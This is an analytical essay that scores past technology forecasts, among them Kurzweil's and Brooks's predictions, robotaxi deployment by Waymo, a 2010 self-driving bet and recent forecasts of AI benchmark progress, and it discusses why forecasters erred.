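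Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 Kurzweil scored the 2009 list himself and judged 127 of 147 predictions (86%) entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to score the same list, and their verdicts divided roughly evenly between right and wrong. In "Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019: the results" (2020), Armstrong reported that 34 volunteers had scored 105 statements from the 2019 list and judged more than half plainly false.

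Many of the statements describe how people will live, so a score depends on whether the judge looks for capability (a device exists) or deployment (most people use it). A generous judge can therefore mark many more of them correct than a strict one. The 105 statements are also not independent tests, because one wrong assumption about speech recognition or virtual reality can make a dozen of them wrong.

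Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, by convincing human judges in conversation that it is a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that this would happen, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much easier version, with five-minute conversations, in "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025). Their judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona.

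If a machine wins Kurzweil the bet, he will have been right about the capability despite being wrong about the price of hardware and about how the software would be developed, which he expected to be through detailed scans of the brain. Winning would therefore be weak evidence for the reasoning that led him to 2029.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, in January 2026, he concludes that his predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. He also reproduces 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that he collected in 2017, most of them by company executives. None of the 18 forecasts whose dates had passed had come true.

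Those executives may not represent informed opinion in 2017. *Self driving car bets* argues that investors were optimistic enough to gamble on the technology, while most experts thought it unlikely to be ready by 2023. But this is one person's recollection, whereas Brooks wrote his list down before anyone knew the results.

Most of Brooks's own predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, which makes them hard to get wrong. He wrote in 2018 that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. He will be right even if the robot arrives in 2090. A good score on such predictions shows that he avoided excessive optimism, but it is weak evidence that he can predict when things will happen.

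He expected the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027 and to build on work already published. He counts large language models as a success for this forecast, since they took off in 2023 and the key paper dates from June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the big thing would be. Counting it as a success is also generous, because language models are a form of deep learning.

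One of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates looks wrong. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In his January 2025 update he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early, but he did not count the prediction as wrong, because remote staff help the cars. The prediction doesn't mention remote staff, though Brooks says everyone then took "driverless" to exclude them.

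Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Waymo's cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. California's data suggest they need it much less often. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter, or one every 204 miles, though this count could miss advice given to cars that don't stop. Brooks also thought in January that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment. Tesla had launched it in Austin by November, although federal regulators opened an investigation the day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

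The steady exponential growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has surprised Brooks more than anything else since 2018. The rocket had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. The total grew by about 38% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Brooks had made no prediction about it, but anyone who had extended a doubling period of about two years would have forecast the total well.

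Brooks said in 2017 that no program could match a beginning student at understanding a page of code, which was true at the time. He inferred that AI was a long way from writing better AI systems than people do. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex solved 29% of a set of short programming problems at the first attempt. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had beaten top human programmers at a world coding competition, according to a headline in Understanding AI. Programs went from below a beginner to above the experts in nine years at most. In his scorecard, Brooks grants that coding assistants have made "real progress", although he calls the field narrow.

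### Robotaxis, 39 years after Munich

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a German motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Brooks wrote in 2017 that real deployment of self-driving cars could well come four, five or six decades after that drive, in 2027, 2037 or 2047.

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). It grew from a couple of markets to 15 over the same period. At the start of 2026 it served five cities and had promised five more for the year, so it expanded faster than promised.

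Waymo had a paid public service in several large cities by 2025, 38 years after the drive near Munich. If that counts as real deployment, Brooks's shortest estimate was about right and his longer ones were too pessimistic. If real deployment means a large share of ordinary journeys, no company is close. Uber reported about 3.5 billion rides and deliveries worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week, which is more than 500 times Waymo's weekly total.

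A forecast of when Waymo will reach Uber's ride volume depends on the growth rate it assumes. Waymo's rides grew tenfold in at most 31 months, which means they doubled about every nine months. At that rate, the nine more doublings needed to match Uber would take about seven years. But growth has slowed in California, where Waymo gives most of its rides. Hubbard finds that rides there in September 2026 were 50% higher than a year earlier, which means doubling in about 20 months. At that rate, nine doublings would take 15 years. Almost half the miles Waymo's cars drove in the state that quarter had no passenger aboard, so the company was increasing its driving faster than it was gaining customers.

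Motorways, the setting of the 1987 demonstration, are now the main obstacle for driverless cars. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction zone and another tried to get past police cars that were slowing the traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended paid freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The 1987 demonstration showed that a car could drive itself along an open motorway, but it gave no measure of how long it would take to build one that could cope with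 whatever turned up there, often enough to satisfy a regulator.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee had made a similar argument in 2010. The economics writer Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before her 16th birthday in 2026. In *A Bet*, Lee (2010) staked $500 against him. Avent would win if a person without a licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, take a nap and wake up at an address in Philadelphia. The car had to be generally available, and nobody could be guiding it, either on board or remotely.

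Waymo, the clear leader, fails to meet these terms in three ways. It serves neither city, its cars don't carry passengers on freeways without a human driver, and remote staff assist them. Lee therefore appears to have won the bet. But he had also written that he doubted consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, which was too pessimistic, since people now take half a million driverless rides a week. Avent would have won a slightly different bet, on a taxi ride across Phoenix.

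### Forecasts of recent AI progress

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a good chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his forecasts and found that most of his errors were underestimates of progress. Some of the article's figures come from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, which also included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

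| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
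| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most of the panel's. He did better on the time horizon, which he expected to reach six hours by the end of the year. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thought they were not far off.

Forecasters did better in an earlier survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, which also confirms the 40% that Todd gives for that date. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasters expected more of AI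 in mathematics by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026, so "almost everyone" is too strong, although the larger errors were still underestimates.

The worst miss was in mathematics research. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (Grace et al., 2024) reports a similar median from the previous year's edition, 27 years, or 2050. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a breakthrough like the one in September at 7% by the end of 2027.

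Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025, when METR's data allowed several doubling periods, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between it and the older trend, but the faster trend lasted. He also misread test scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is a doubling and so equivalent to one from 10% to 20%.

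Counting doublings of a percentage score works only while the score is low, because 60% can't double. The odds of success can keep doubling as the score approaches 100%. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in nine months, which took the odds from 0.67 to 15.7, or 4.6 doublings. Extending the percentages in a straight line or as an exponential would soon have produced errors in different directions.

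Todd's misses are weak independent evidence that forecasters are always too cautious, because they all fall within the same 18 months and a single acceleration in AI could have produced nearly all of them. Experts did better over a longer period. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall. *Language models surprised us* points out that researchers rarely register predictions in advance, so many stories of astonished experts rest on memory.

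Cautious forecasts about deployment have been right so far. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he finds none. The same people could underestimate AI's progress in mathematics by decades and still be right about the economy.

### Larger studies of old forecasts

Famous forecasters are a poor sample, because people remember them for being spectacularly right or wrong. A few researchers have scored whole collections instead.

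In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. The judges in Richard Albright's "What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?" (2002) found that slightly under half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, against fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the cost of the underlying electronics, which fell steadily for decades and so let forecasters see what would become affordable.

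This supports forecasting from trends, but it is a single list by two men who worked mainly by judgement. It shows that experts did well in a field that had a long, steady trend, not that they would have done better in other fields by looking for one.

Shannon Fye and colleagues made a more direct comparison in "An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts" (2013). Of the nine features of past forecasts they examined, only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts, however, had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye's team concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasts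 were as likely to be too early as too late, which is evidence against a general rule that technology takes longer than people think.

Quantitative methods may have done better partly because they were used on easier questions. Forecasters extend a trend when someone has measured one, as with the price of memory, and rely on experts for things like a household robot, which would be harder to date by any method. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than the rest, and Fye's team could not explain why.

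Vague wording in old forecasts limits all such studies. For Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for good evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. He reported in "How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?" (2019) that most old forecasts were too imprecise to score with confidence or gave no probabilities. Lee and Avent's bet, which specified a route, a date and a judge, was more precise than any of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of 100 innovations.
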